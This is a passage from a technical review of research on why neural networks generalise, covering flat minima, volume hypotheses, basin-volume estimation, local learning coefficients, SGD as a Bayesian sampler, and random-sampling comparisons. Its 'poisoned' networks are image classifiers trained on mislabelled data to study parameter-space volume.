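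They call this catastrophic overtraining. They conclude from controlled experiments and a theoretical analysis that longer pre-training makes the parameters steadily more sensitive to many kinds of change, including fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuned copies of BERT and OLMo less stable.

Springer and colleagues found that the more sensitive model did worse after further training had changed its weights. This does not support the flat minima hypothesis, which is that a flatter network does better on new data before any such change. A model whose performance drops when its weights move will suffer when further training moves them, whether or not that sensitivity affected how well it generalised before. The finding does give developers a reason to care about sensitivity, particularly if they plan to fine-tune a model, and it suggests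 that more pre-training can improve a model while making it more fragile.

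## 2020 to 2026: measuring the volume around a trained network

The argument that training favours broad regions is about their volume, but most of the evidence so far concerns curvature. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) argued explicitly about volume, claiming that the basins of attraction of good minima fill almost all of the space where training starts, so nearly every run ends at a network that generalises.

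They first checked how much SGD noise matters. With 10,000 MNIST images, three small networks scored between 96.9% and 97.9% on test images after full-batch training, and between 97.9% and 98.5% with batches of 128. As in Keskar and colleagues' experiments, reducing the noise lowered accuracy only slightly.

Without noise, the starting weights alone determine where a training run ends. The fact that nearly all runs end well therefore shows that the good basins of attraction are large, but it doesn't explain why.

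Wu and colleagues explained generalisation by proposing that good minima lie in wide valleys. They couldn't measure a basin of attraction, so they used the Hessian as a proxy. A quadratic valley with curvatures $h_1,\dots,h_k$ has a volume proportional to $(h_1h_2\cdots h_k)^{-1/2}$, so a small product of the largest eigenvalues suggests a large volume. They obtained bad networks by adding wrongly labelled images to the training set. For a network with 3,781 parameters and a training set containing 512 correctly labelled images, the bad solutions had much larger eigenvalues than the good ones. But the measure couldn't distinguish between networks of similar accuracy, and they concluded that a better one would have to cover more than the immediate neighbourhood of the minimum.

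### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at weights θ is then proportional to

$$\rho(\theta)\,e^{-NL(\theta)}$$

where ρ is a prior, usually the distribution of the random starting weights, and NL(θ) is the total loss over the N training examples. If two regions have the same low loss, training favours whichever holds more of the prior. Generalisation would come entirely from the architecture, which gives simple functions more of the parameter space.

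They think the strong version is probably false for real networks, because it fails inside a single valley. Suppose a valley has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The posterior's spread in the steep direction is a tenth of its spread in the shallow one. Running gradient descent without noise for one unit of time shrinks the spread by a factor of $e^{100}$ in the steep direction and only $e$ in the shallow one. Noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually restore the posterior, but SGD noise tends to be stronger in directions of higher curvature.

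Their between-basin version avoids this problem. It allows any distribution within a low-loss region and requires only that the probability of ending in the region be proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood containing it.

They also give a looser version that can be written as an equation. For two low-loss regions A and B, let $\mu_0$ be the probability that random starting weights already lie in a region, and let d be the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability of points there. Then

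$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{d_A}{d_B}$$

Before training, both factors are 1 and the last term is zero. The hypothesis is that the volume term is still the larger of the two when training ends. If good networks start with $10^{1000}$ times the probability of bad ones, training would have to favour each bad point by the same factor to make good and bad networks equally likely.

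Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis by test performance instead, as the claim that among weights with no training error, those that generalise well fill a large volume. They find that SGD's advantage over random sampling of weights generally shrinks as training data grows. They object to treating volume as a fundamental explanation, because whether a network generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set. They see the large volumes of networks that generalise well as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions. Scherlis and Belrose also attribute the volumes to that bias, so the two papers disagree mostly about which fact to call the explanation.

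### Measuring along random directions

Huang and colleagues measured volume by walking away from a trained network. They picked a random direction u, moved the weights along it until the training loss crossed 0.1, and recorded the distance r(u). A narrow cone of directions covers a volume proportional to $r^n$, so the volume of the whole region is

$$V=\omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big]$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. In a plane, if the radius is 1 in half of the directions and 2 in the other half, the average of r² is 2.5 and the area is 2.5π.

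They used 3,000 directions for each network. For the two kinds of network they trained on house numbers, the volume around good minima was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than around bad ones. In a network with 270,000 parameters, roughly the size of their CIFAR-10 network, a radius 9% larger in every direction is enough to produce that difference in volume.

They attribute the difference to bad networks classifying some training points correctly by only a small margin. They plotted this for the swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes of points wind around each other. The good network's boundary between the classes ran far from the training points, while the bad network's boundary passed close to them and left some correctly classified points in small isolated regions. Changing the weights moves the boundary, and a small change is enough to make the bad network misclassify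 some training points.

Huang and colleagues then designed a problem whose natural solution is sharp. The two classes formed rings, and a circle between the rings separated them. Training found the circle when the rings were well apart, but when the rings were close together it found irregular boundaries that stayed away from most of the points. This fits their account, since the narrower gap made the circle sensitive to small changes in the weights. But a narrow gap may also make the circle harder to learn for reasons unrelated to volume.

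### Why the estimate falls short

Raising the radius to the power n makes the average extremely unstable. With n = 1,000, a direction with twice the radius counts $2^{1000}$ times as much, or about $10^{301}$. The largest sampled radius therefore determines almost the entire estimate, and the directions that contribute most to the volume may be too rare to appear in the sample.

Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half its axes of length 10 and the other half of length 1, measured from the centre. Its volume is $\omega_n$ times the product of these lengths, so the average of $r^n$ should be $10^{500}$. A random direction divides its squared length about equally between the long and short axes, which gives

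$$\frac{1}{r^2}\approx\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{100}+\frac12\cdot1=0.505$$

The radius is about 1.41, and its 1,000th power is only about $10^{148}$. The best of 3,000 directions would typically give about $10^{184}$, which is more than 300 orders of magnitude too small. The formula is correct on average only because extremely rare directions, almost parallel to the long axes, have enormous values.

Scherlis and Belrose show that the estimate, when wrong, is nearly always too low. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$, so an estimate is in effect a lower bound. Comparing two networks by lower bounds is risky, because the estimate may miss more of one volume than of the other. Fan and colleagues defend the method by noting that the differences they measured were very large and that sampling 50 directions gave the same trends as sampling 500. This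 agreement shows that the trends are reproducible, but both samples could miss the same rare directions.

### Sampling the long directions

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by importance sampling. They choose long directions more often and then correct for having done so. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P, which gives v = Pu, and measure the radius along $\hat v=v/\|v\|$. If P has determinant 1, the volume is still

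$$V=\omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\left(\frac{r(\hat v)}{\|v\|}\right)^n\right]$$

For the ellipsoid above, the best P stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor. The ratio in brackets is then √10 for every direction, so a single sample gives the exact answer, $10^{500}$.

P has to come from an estimate of the curvature, because real neighbourhoods are not ellipsoids with known axes. The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which provides such an estimate with little extra computation. Since overestimates are so unlikely, the choice of P that gives the largest volume is the most accurate. In a network with 4,810 parameters, using only the diagonal of the Hessian gave much larger volumes than random directions did, while using the full Hessian hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose were surprised by this and could only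 guess at the reason.

They made two other changes. Some weights have no effect at all, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every image, and the ordinary volume is infinite along those directions. They therefore weighted each point by its probability under the Gaussian distribution of starting weights, which replaces $r^n/n$ for each random direction by

$$\int_0^{r(u)}\rho(\theta+su)\,s^{n-1}\,ds$$

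The result is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall in the neighbourhood. They also replaced the limit on the loss with a limit on how much the network's predictions change, measured by their average KL divergence from the original predictions. This is a stricter condition, because two networks can have the same loss and different predictions.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one as

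$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^8}}$$

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They compared predictions on only 20 passages of text, so a network in this neighbourhood might still behave differently elsewhere. The estimate amounts to about 39 bits per parameter, whereas computers commonly store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer. Either the true probability is much higher, or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution, where even a sizeable neighbourhood has little probability. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates come to the truth.

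The estimated probability also fell throughout Pythia's training, steeply at first and then more slowly. A network that has learned more needs a longer description. So training doesn't simply increase volume, and the hypothesis makes sense only as a comparison between networks that fit the data about equally well.

### Poisoned networks

A "poisoned" network is trained to fit the ordinary data while getting other examples wrong. Scherlis and Belrose used Huang and colleagues' method to train a poisoned ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had a smaller volume than the ordinary one, with or without importance sampling. The same was true when they measured volume on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

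For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the ordinary one. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on the poisoned and held-back images began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first only slowed learning and that the network memorised the wrong answers later.

Fan and colleagues repeated the test with 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to reduce the volume noticeably, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with only a small number of mislabelled images.

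These experiments support the claim that an individual bad network occupies much less space than an ordinary one, but they are weaker evidence about the total volume of bad networks. Each picture of a digit has nine wrong labels, so 10,500 pictures can be mislabelled in $9^{10,500}$ ways, which is more than $10^{10,000}$. If each mislabelling had its own region as large as the bad ones Huang and colleagues measured, together these regions could make up for a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues had 531,000 extra house-number images available for poisoning. The gap they measured was a minimum, and the real one may be far larger, but measuring one region at a time can't settle which kind of network fills more space overall.

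### Networks trained on more data

Fan and colleagues compared ordinary networks with better ones, which they made by adding correctly labelled data instead of poisoned data. They trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, from 60 images to all 60,000, and measured every network's volume using only the loss on the 60 images. All the networks fitted those images, so training on them alone could have produced any of the networks.

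The network trained on only the 60 images had the largest volume and the lowest test accuracy. A fully connected network reached 67.5% accuracy when trained on those 60 and 97.7% when trained on all the images. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the low-data networks were also flatter when Fan and colleagues compared the average or the shortest distance to the cutoff, so the result doesn't depend only on a few very long directions.

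This result supports the claim that training favours large volumes. The loss landscape for 60 images contains a network with 97.7% accuracy, but its volume is so small that training on 60 images never reaches it. The result also contradicts the flat minima hypothesis, because the sharper networks generalise far better.

This result doesn't contradict the description-length bounds, which allow a sharp minimum to have a low error. The better network contains information from 59,940 other images, so specifying it takes too many bits for 60 examples to give a tight bound.

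Adding data changes the loss landscape as well as the network. In nearly all their experiments, Fan and colleagues found that the volume around a given network shrank when they measured it on more examples, because weight changes that had been harmless now caused errors. The region that was largest with little data shrank fastest or disappeared, and a relatively small region became the largest. Wrongly labelled data reduced the volume more than the same amount of correctly labelled data, which suggests that most sharp minima generalise poorly and a few generalise very well. If so, searching directly for the good sharp minima would be a poor strategy.

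### A power law

In the image experiments, the volume around the network that training found shrank regularly with the size D of its training set. Fan and colleagues describe the trend by the largest radius in their sample:

$$r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha}$$

| Network and data | Exponent α | Test accuracy, all the data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.18 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
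| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.09 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | 75.5% | 23.0% |

With an exponent of −0.18, a thousand times more data reduces the radius to a little under 30% of what it was. The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so the volume falls by roughly 130,000 orders of magnitude.

On each dataset, the more accurate convolutional network had the less negative exponent. Fan and colleagues suggest that when an architecture suits the data, a small sample already gives a landscape similar to a large sample's, so adding data changes it less.

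The exponent depends on the loss cutoff and on how the random changes to the weights are scaled. For the first row of the table, it became −0.26 with a cutoff of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and −0.09 when the changes weren't scaled to the size of the weights. If each valley were quadratic with a floor at zero loss, lowering the cutoff would shrink every radius by the same factor and leave the exponent unchanged, so the valleys can't all have this shape. Comparisons between architectures are meaningful only with the same cutoff and scaling.

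### Where the pattern breaks down

On the swiss roll and on modular arithmetic (computing with remainders after division by 97), the pattern held for small training sets but not for large ones. With enough data, the volume around a trained network was sometimes smaller than the volume around networks trained on even more data. Volumes also varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes.

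Fan and colleagues explain these cases with their earlier point that small regions can together have more volume than large ones if there are enough of them. This is possible, but nobody counted the regions. If a large region counts as evidence for the volume hypothesis and a small one as a sign that there must be many others, measuring single regions can't refute the hypothesis.

Networks trained on modular arithmetic also show grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs and found that the volume shrank steadily while the training loss hardly changed. The volume was already shrinking while test accuracy was still flat, and accuracy then rose dramatically. One might have expected the volume to grow instead, as the network moved from a small region where it memorises to a large one where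 it generalises. They note that earlier studies of grokked networks found simple solutions based on the cyclic structure of the task. This suggests that a function can have a short description even when its weights need high precision.

When the training set was fixed and the training method changed, the usual association between larger volume and better generalisation mostly returned. Smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation both gave larger volumes and somewhat higher accuracy. When only the random seed varied, the relationship was noisy and depended on the problem. Whether larger volume accompanies better or worse generalisation therefore depends on what made the networks differ.

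### The local learning coefficient

All these volumes depend on a cutoff that the experimenter chooses. An alternative is to ask how quickly the volume shrinks as the cutoff falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, developed this idea from singular learning theory, Watanabe's theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(c) be the volume near a minimum where the loss is within c of its lowest value. As c approaches zero,

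$$V(c)\approx k\,c^{\lambda}$$

where k is a constant, and some minima need an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is also the number of extra bits needed to locate the region when the tolerance c is halved. The definition uses the expected loss over all possible data, which researchers have to approximate with the training loss.

For an ordinary quadratic minimum in n dimensions, every radius is proportional to √c, so λ = n/2. It is lower where the minimum is degenerate, meaning that the loss stays level, or rises more slowly than a quadratic, in some directions. Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters:

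- For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area πc, so λ = 1.
- For $w_1^2w_2^4$, the region is a cross around the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is $8c^{1/4}-4c^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/4.

At c = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003 and the cross an area of 0.76.

The coefficient λ avoids the rescaling objection, because a smooth, invertible change of variables doesn't affect it. In the earlier one-unit example, with loss (ab − 1)², the region around any point on the curve is a strip whose width is proportional to √c. The strip is much narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), but λ = 1/2 at both.

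Because of this invariance, λ does not measure steepness. Valleys with curvature 100 and 0.01 have the same λ and differ only in the constant k. λ is therefore closer to a count of the directions that affect the loss than to a measure of flatness.

Its link to training comes from Bayesian statistics. The posterior probability of a region depends on the integral of $e^{-NL(\theta)}$ over it, weighted by the prior. The integrand is substantial only where the loss is within about 1/N of its minimum, and the volume of that part is proportional to $N^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

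$$F\approx N\,L(\theta^*)+\lambda\ln N$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 500, and another has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 1,000. With 50,000 examples, their free energies are about 6,400 and 11,300, so the simpler region is more probable despite its higher loss. With a million examples, they are about 26,900 and 23,800, so the more accurate region is more probable. This resembles Fan and colleagues' finding that more data leads training to solutions that were too small to find with less data, but the formula describes Bayesian sampling, and SGD may behave differently.

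To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained network and measure the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{N}{\ln N}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\Big)$$

The sampler takes gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards θ*. Its noise is set so that, if one ignores the pull, the weights in a direction of curvature h have variance ln N/(Nh). The average rise in loss from that direction is then

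$$\tfrac12\,h\cdot\frac{\ln N}{Nh}=\frac{\ln N}{2N}$$

which contributes exactly 1/2 to the estimate, whatever the curvature. A completely level direction contributes nothing.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. They then applied it to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most of the runs reached almost zero training loss. But as in the earlier studies of sharpness, the training settings could explain both the lower coefficients and the higher accuracy.

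The sampler may also fail to converge. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that convergence is not theoretically guaranteed, and gives an algorithm that computes the exact coefficient for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for a wider class of networks. Results like these provide known values for testing the estimates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the coefficient to grokking.

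A 2025 measurement by Scherlis and Belrose appears to conflict with the theory. When they varied the cutoff $c$ for Pythia 31M, the volume grew roughly as $c^{n/2}$, as it would around an ordinary quadratic minimum, whereas earlier estimates of the coefficient had always been below $n/2$. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because the Gaussian weighting cuts off the flat directions.

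This exponent could also be an artefact of their estimator. For the loss $w_1^2$ in a plane, where $w_2$ has no effect, the region with loss below c is a strip of width 2√c, so λ = 1/2. But along almost any random direction, the distance to the edge of the strip is proportional to √c. The area estimated from its square is then proportional to c, which suggests λ = 1. Only directions almost parallel to the strip would correct the exponent, and a random sample is unlikely to include them in a space with millions of dimensions.

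## 2021 to 2026: whether most networks that fit the data generalise

Measurements around single networks do not show how much of parameter space good and bad networks fill in total. Drawing networks at random does, because each kind turns up in proportion to its total volume. If most random networks that fit the training data also did well on new data, the architecture alone could explain generalisation, and SGD would mainly be a fast way to find one of them. If most did badly, training would have to favour good networks for a reason other than their volume.

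### Guess and check

The simplest way to draw such networks is called guess and check:

1. Draw all the weights at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Test the network on the training examples.
3. Keep it if it makes no errors. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

Suppose that one function fills $10^{-6}$ of parameter space, another fills $10^{-9}$, and both fit the training data. Guess and check, which draws networks at random and keeps those that fit, finds the first function 1,000 times as often as the second. If only the first generalises, and no other function fits the data, 99.9% of the networks that guess and check keeps will generalise. But if a million different functions fit the data without generalising, and each fills $10^{-9}$ of the space, together they fill $10^{-3}$, and guess and check keeps 1,000 networks that don't generalise for every one that does.

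The drawback is that running guess and check directly is practical only for tiny training sets, because larger ones take too many tries. With two classes, labels chosen by coin toss fit 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further example halves the chance. Networks don't label images by coin toss, so their chances of a fit differ, but those chances still fall very quickly as examples are added.

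### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit is a form of Bayesian inference. The prior is P(f), the probability that random weights compute the function f. For a function that fits the training set S, the posterior probability is

$$P_B(f\,|\,S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this with the probability that SGD ends at f, which measures the size of f's basin of attraction.

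In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible lists of answers, and only 166,751 contain three errors or fewer. To estimate how likely SGD was to find each function, they trained a million networks, stopped each at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each list occurred.

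Guess and check would never find a network that fits 10,000 images, so for the Bayesian side they used a Gaussian process. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of a great many small contributions. The outputs on any set of images then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance K depends only on the images, the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Conditioning on the training labels becomes a calculation instead of a search. If y lists the training labels as 1 or −1, the outputs on the test images E have mean

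$$K_{ES}\,(K_{SS}+s^2I)^{-1}\,y$$

and covariance

$$K_{EE}-K_{ES}\,(K_{SS}+s^2I)^{-1}K_{SE}$$

where s² is the variance of the noise assumed in the labels. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as the predicted class.

The Gaussian process and SGD gave very similar answers, with average test errors of 1.61% and 1.88%. The same few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The two methods' probabilities for a given list typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although an average list has a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of SGD.

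They conclude that networks generalise mainly because of the bias in P(f), which exists before training. Training settings made a much smaller difference. With the Adam optimiser, for example, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The agreement depends on the data, though. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the average error was 5.80% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for SGD. The lists that both methods found held 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD still found nearly all the lists that were probable under the Gaussian process, but most of its runs ended at improbable ones. Random labels reduce the differences in volume, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that volume predicts where training ends only if those differences are large enough to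 outweigh everything else that affects training.

The Gaussian process with squared error also imposes a stricter condition than guess and check, which only requires outputs to have the correct sign. Suppose the outputs for one training image and one test image each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the training output is exactly 1, the test output is positive with probability 98%. If the training output only has to be positive, the probability is 86%. The squared-error version therefore samples networks that fit the labels by a clear margin, and these may generalise better than networks that only just fit. With cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues required only the correct classes, but this needed a further approximation, and the results matched trained networks less closely.

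### Guess and check on real networks

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on ordinary small networks, which avoids assuming infinite width. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reports that Chiang's group found that random and SGD-trained networks with similar losses had similar test accuracy, after correcting for the size of the weights. Chiang's group therefore argued for the volume hypothesis and treated any bias of SGD as secondary.

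Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight between −1 and 1, which gives the network very large outputs. If the correct class leads the other by m, the cross-entropy penalty and the size of its gradient with respect to m are

$$\ln(1+e^{-m})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At m = 1 the gradient is 0.27, but at m = 20 it is about $2\times10^{-9}$. A network with large outputs therefore almost stops learning once it classifies every training image correctly, even if the boundary between the classes passes close to some of those images. Standard starting weights are scaled to each layer to avoid such problems.

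Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks from SGD and 2,000 from guess and check, all fitted to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guess and check networks 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The guess and check result hardly changed, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class these networks pick.

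They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already made no training errors. SGD improved almost all of them, with results much like those of ordinary training. Even after training error reaches zero, therefore, SGD moves the network towards a part of the zero-error region that generalises better and that random sampling rarely finds.

Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, and their boundary between the classes lay further from the images. For random networks, width made little difference to accuracy or to the chance of fitting the data. Extra depth made random networks worse, and either harmed SGD-trained networks or made no difference. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

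Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks improve with width when their losses are similar. To compare losses, they divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight layers. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the image changes, and found that random networks at the same loss got worse with width. Because the choice of divisor reverses the result, they base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no divisor.

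Peleg and Hein's results contradict the claim that random networks generalise as well as trained ones, but the architecture still matters. With 16 training examples, random networks that fitted the data were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.3% for SGD. They therefore achieved about 70% of SGD's improvement over guessing. However, the task was to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart, which is easy, and these comparisons never used more than 32 training examples.

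### Counting networks with a random walk

With larger training sets, randomly drawn weights rarely fit the data, so comparing volumes requires another method. Checking every possible setting of the weights is impractical even for tiny networks. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a perceptron, the simplest neural network. If it has 100 weights and each can only be 1 or −1, there are $2^{100}$ possible settings, and checking a billion per second would take more than $10^{13}$ years.

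The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates the counts from a random walk. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that get A training examples and Q test examples right. For binary weights, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from any setting of the weights, with an estimate of g = 1 for every pair (A, Q).
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and work out the new pair (A′, Q′).
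3. Accept the change with probability
$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and reset the record of visits. Repeat until f is almost 1.

If a million settings have 60% test accuracy and 1,000 have 70%, a walk that accepted every change would spend about 1,000 times as long at 60%. In the Wang–Landau walk, each visit to 60% raises the estimated number of settings with that accuracy, which makes another visit less likely. The walk visits both accuracies equally often only when the ratio of the two estimates is about 1,000 to 1. The algorithm can therefore find the ratio of the two counts without visiting every setting.

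Mele and colleagues used the method to count networks by training error. Testing the volume hypothesis also requires sorting the networks by their performance on new data.

### High-volume networks that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied freezing) did this for networks with continuous weights in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). They treated the weights as the positions of atoms in an imaginary molecule and the training loss as the molecule's energy. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test accuracy. They limited each weight to a fixed range, since the total volume would otherwise be infinite. For larger networks they used a version of the algorithm that moves all the weights at once, as in simulations of molecules.

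In one experiment, a convolutional network with 362 parameters learned to read digits from 250 MNIST images. At a training loss of 0.04, networks with an accuracy of about 76% filled the largest volume of parameter space, while SGD reached 68%. To check this, Yang and colleagues simulated the imaginary molecule at a low temperature. Its accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even when they looked only at moments with a loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so a falling loss can't fully explain the rise.

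They call this the high-entropy advantage. They also found it in a toy problem with 40 training points in two spirals, in predicting house prices, and in a 43,604-parameter residual network that learned to tell deer from frogs. They then trained only the final part of a chemical language model, and the high-volume networks did about as well as those trained with SGD, or slightly better.

In another spiral problem, the advantage shrank as the hidden layers grew from 30 units and disappeared at 1,000, where the network had just over a million parameters. The comparison there was with Adam, because SGD did much worse. The advantage is therefore clearest in networks that least resemble modern ones. A network with 362 parameters has little spare capacity for 250 images of ten digits, and gradient training may work badly in networks that narrow. Even at the largest width, though, high-volume networks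 did about as well as trained ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

### The effect of more data

Peleg and Hein found that random networks do worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues found that they often do better. Pakman and colleagues propose that the amount of training data explains the disagreement. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights. Each weight was either 1 or −1, and nearly all were in fully connected layers. The networks sorted MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into ten classes, after training on 30, 300 or 600 images.

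To keep the computation manageable, they counted only networks with at most five training errors, and only within a range of test accuracies that included the peak. Several walks covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest computation took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk. Among networks with no training errors, the count fell so steeply on both sides of the peak that a network drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy near it. They took the accuracy at the peak as the result of random sampling and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent, which also had binary weights.

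The ranges below cover three architectures: a basic one, a deeper one and a wider one.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5–30.9% | 55.2–59.5% | 25.7–30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6–70.5% | 78.8–84.1% | 8.3–16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 72.9–77.1% | 85.5–89.0% | 11.9–13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7–33.4% | 53.6–61.2% | 21.2–27.8 |
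| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 61.5–62.1% | 72.8–77.5% | 11.3–15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 65.6–68.1% | 71.0–79.6% | 5.4–11.5 |

Across both datasets, the gap was 21 to 30 points with 30 training images and 5 to 14 points with 600. It shrank in most cases as the training set grew, but for the deeper network on MNIST it widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The peak in the count also narrowed with more data, so networks that fitted the training set differed less from one another in accuracy.

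Random sampling can fall further behind gradient descent in relative terms even when the gap in percentage points shrinks. With 30 training images from MNIST, the basic network had an error rate of 71.5% under random sampling and 41.3% under gradient descent, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 images, the rates were 25.0% and 11.5%, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Because 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, these results don't show whether the gap would close with more data.

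Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling here didn't depend on noise from small batches, which is supposed to help training escape sharp valleys. Full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 cases, though often by less than the variation between runs.

The amount of data also can't fully explain why the studies disagree. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues found that high-volume networks beat SGD by 8 points. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling did worse than gradient descent by at least 8 points, and worse than small-batch training by at least 6. Yang and colleagues also found an advantage on the spiral problem with 40 training points, not many more than the 32 images that Peleg and Hein used.

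The studies differ in other ways that may matter. One used continuous weights, with a few hundred parameters in its MNIST network, and the other used binary weights and far more parameters. They also define a good fit differently. Yang and colleagues compared networks at the same low training loss, and when weights are limited to a fixed range, a very low loss requires the correct class to lead by a clear margin. Pakman and colleagues required only zero errors, so their count includes networks that barely fit. Guess and check differs from the Gaussian process with squared error in the same way. This difference may explain why sampling looks better in some studies than in others, but testing that explanation would require applying both conditions to the same network and data.

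The three studies also had different results on width. Peleg and Hein found that width had little effect on random networks, while in Pakman and colleagues' experiments the wider network did slightly better than the basic one in five of six comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that widening a network reduced the advantage of high volume over gradient training. Pakman and colleagues think these differences depend on the particular networks and datasets.

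### A guarantee for random guessing

There is a mathematical reason to expect random sampling to improve with more data. Suppose that a random draw has probability q of computing the correct function, which is right on every possible input. The correct function always passes the check, so guess and check needs at most 1/q draws on average. Each draw before that gives a bad network a chance to pass by luck. The counting argument for short descriptions then applies, with 1/q in place of the $2^k$ possible descriptions. With probability at least 1 − p,

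$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/q)+\ln(1/p)}{N}$$

Pakman and colleagues credit this line of argument to two papers from 2024, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

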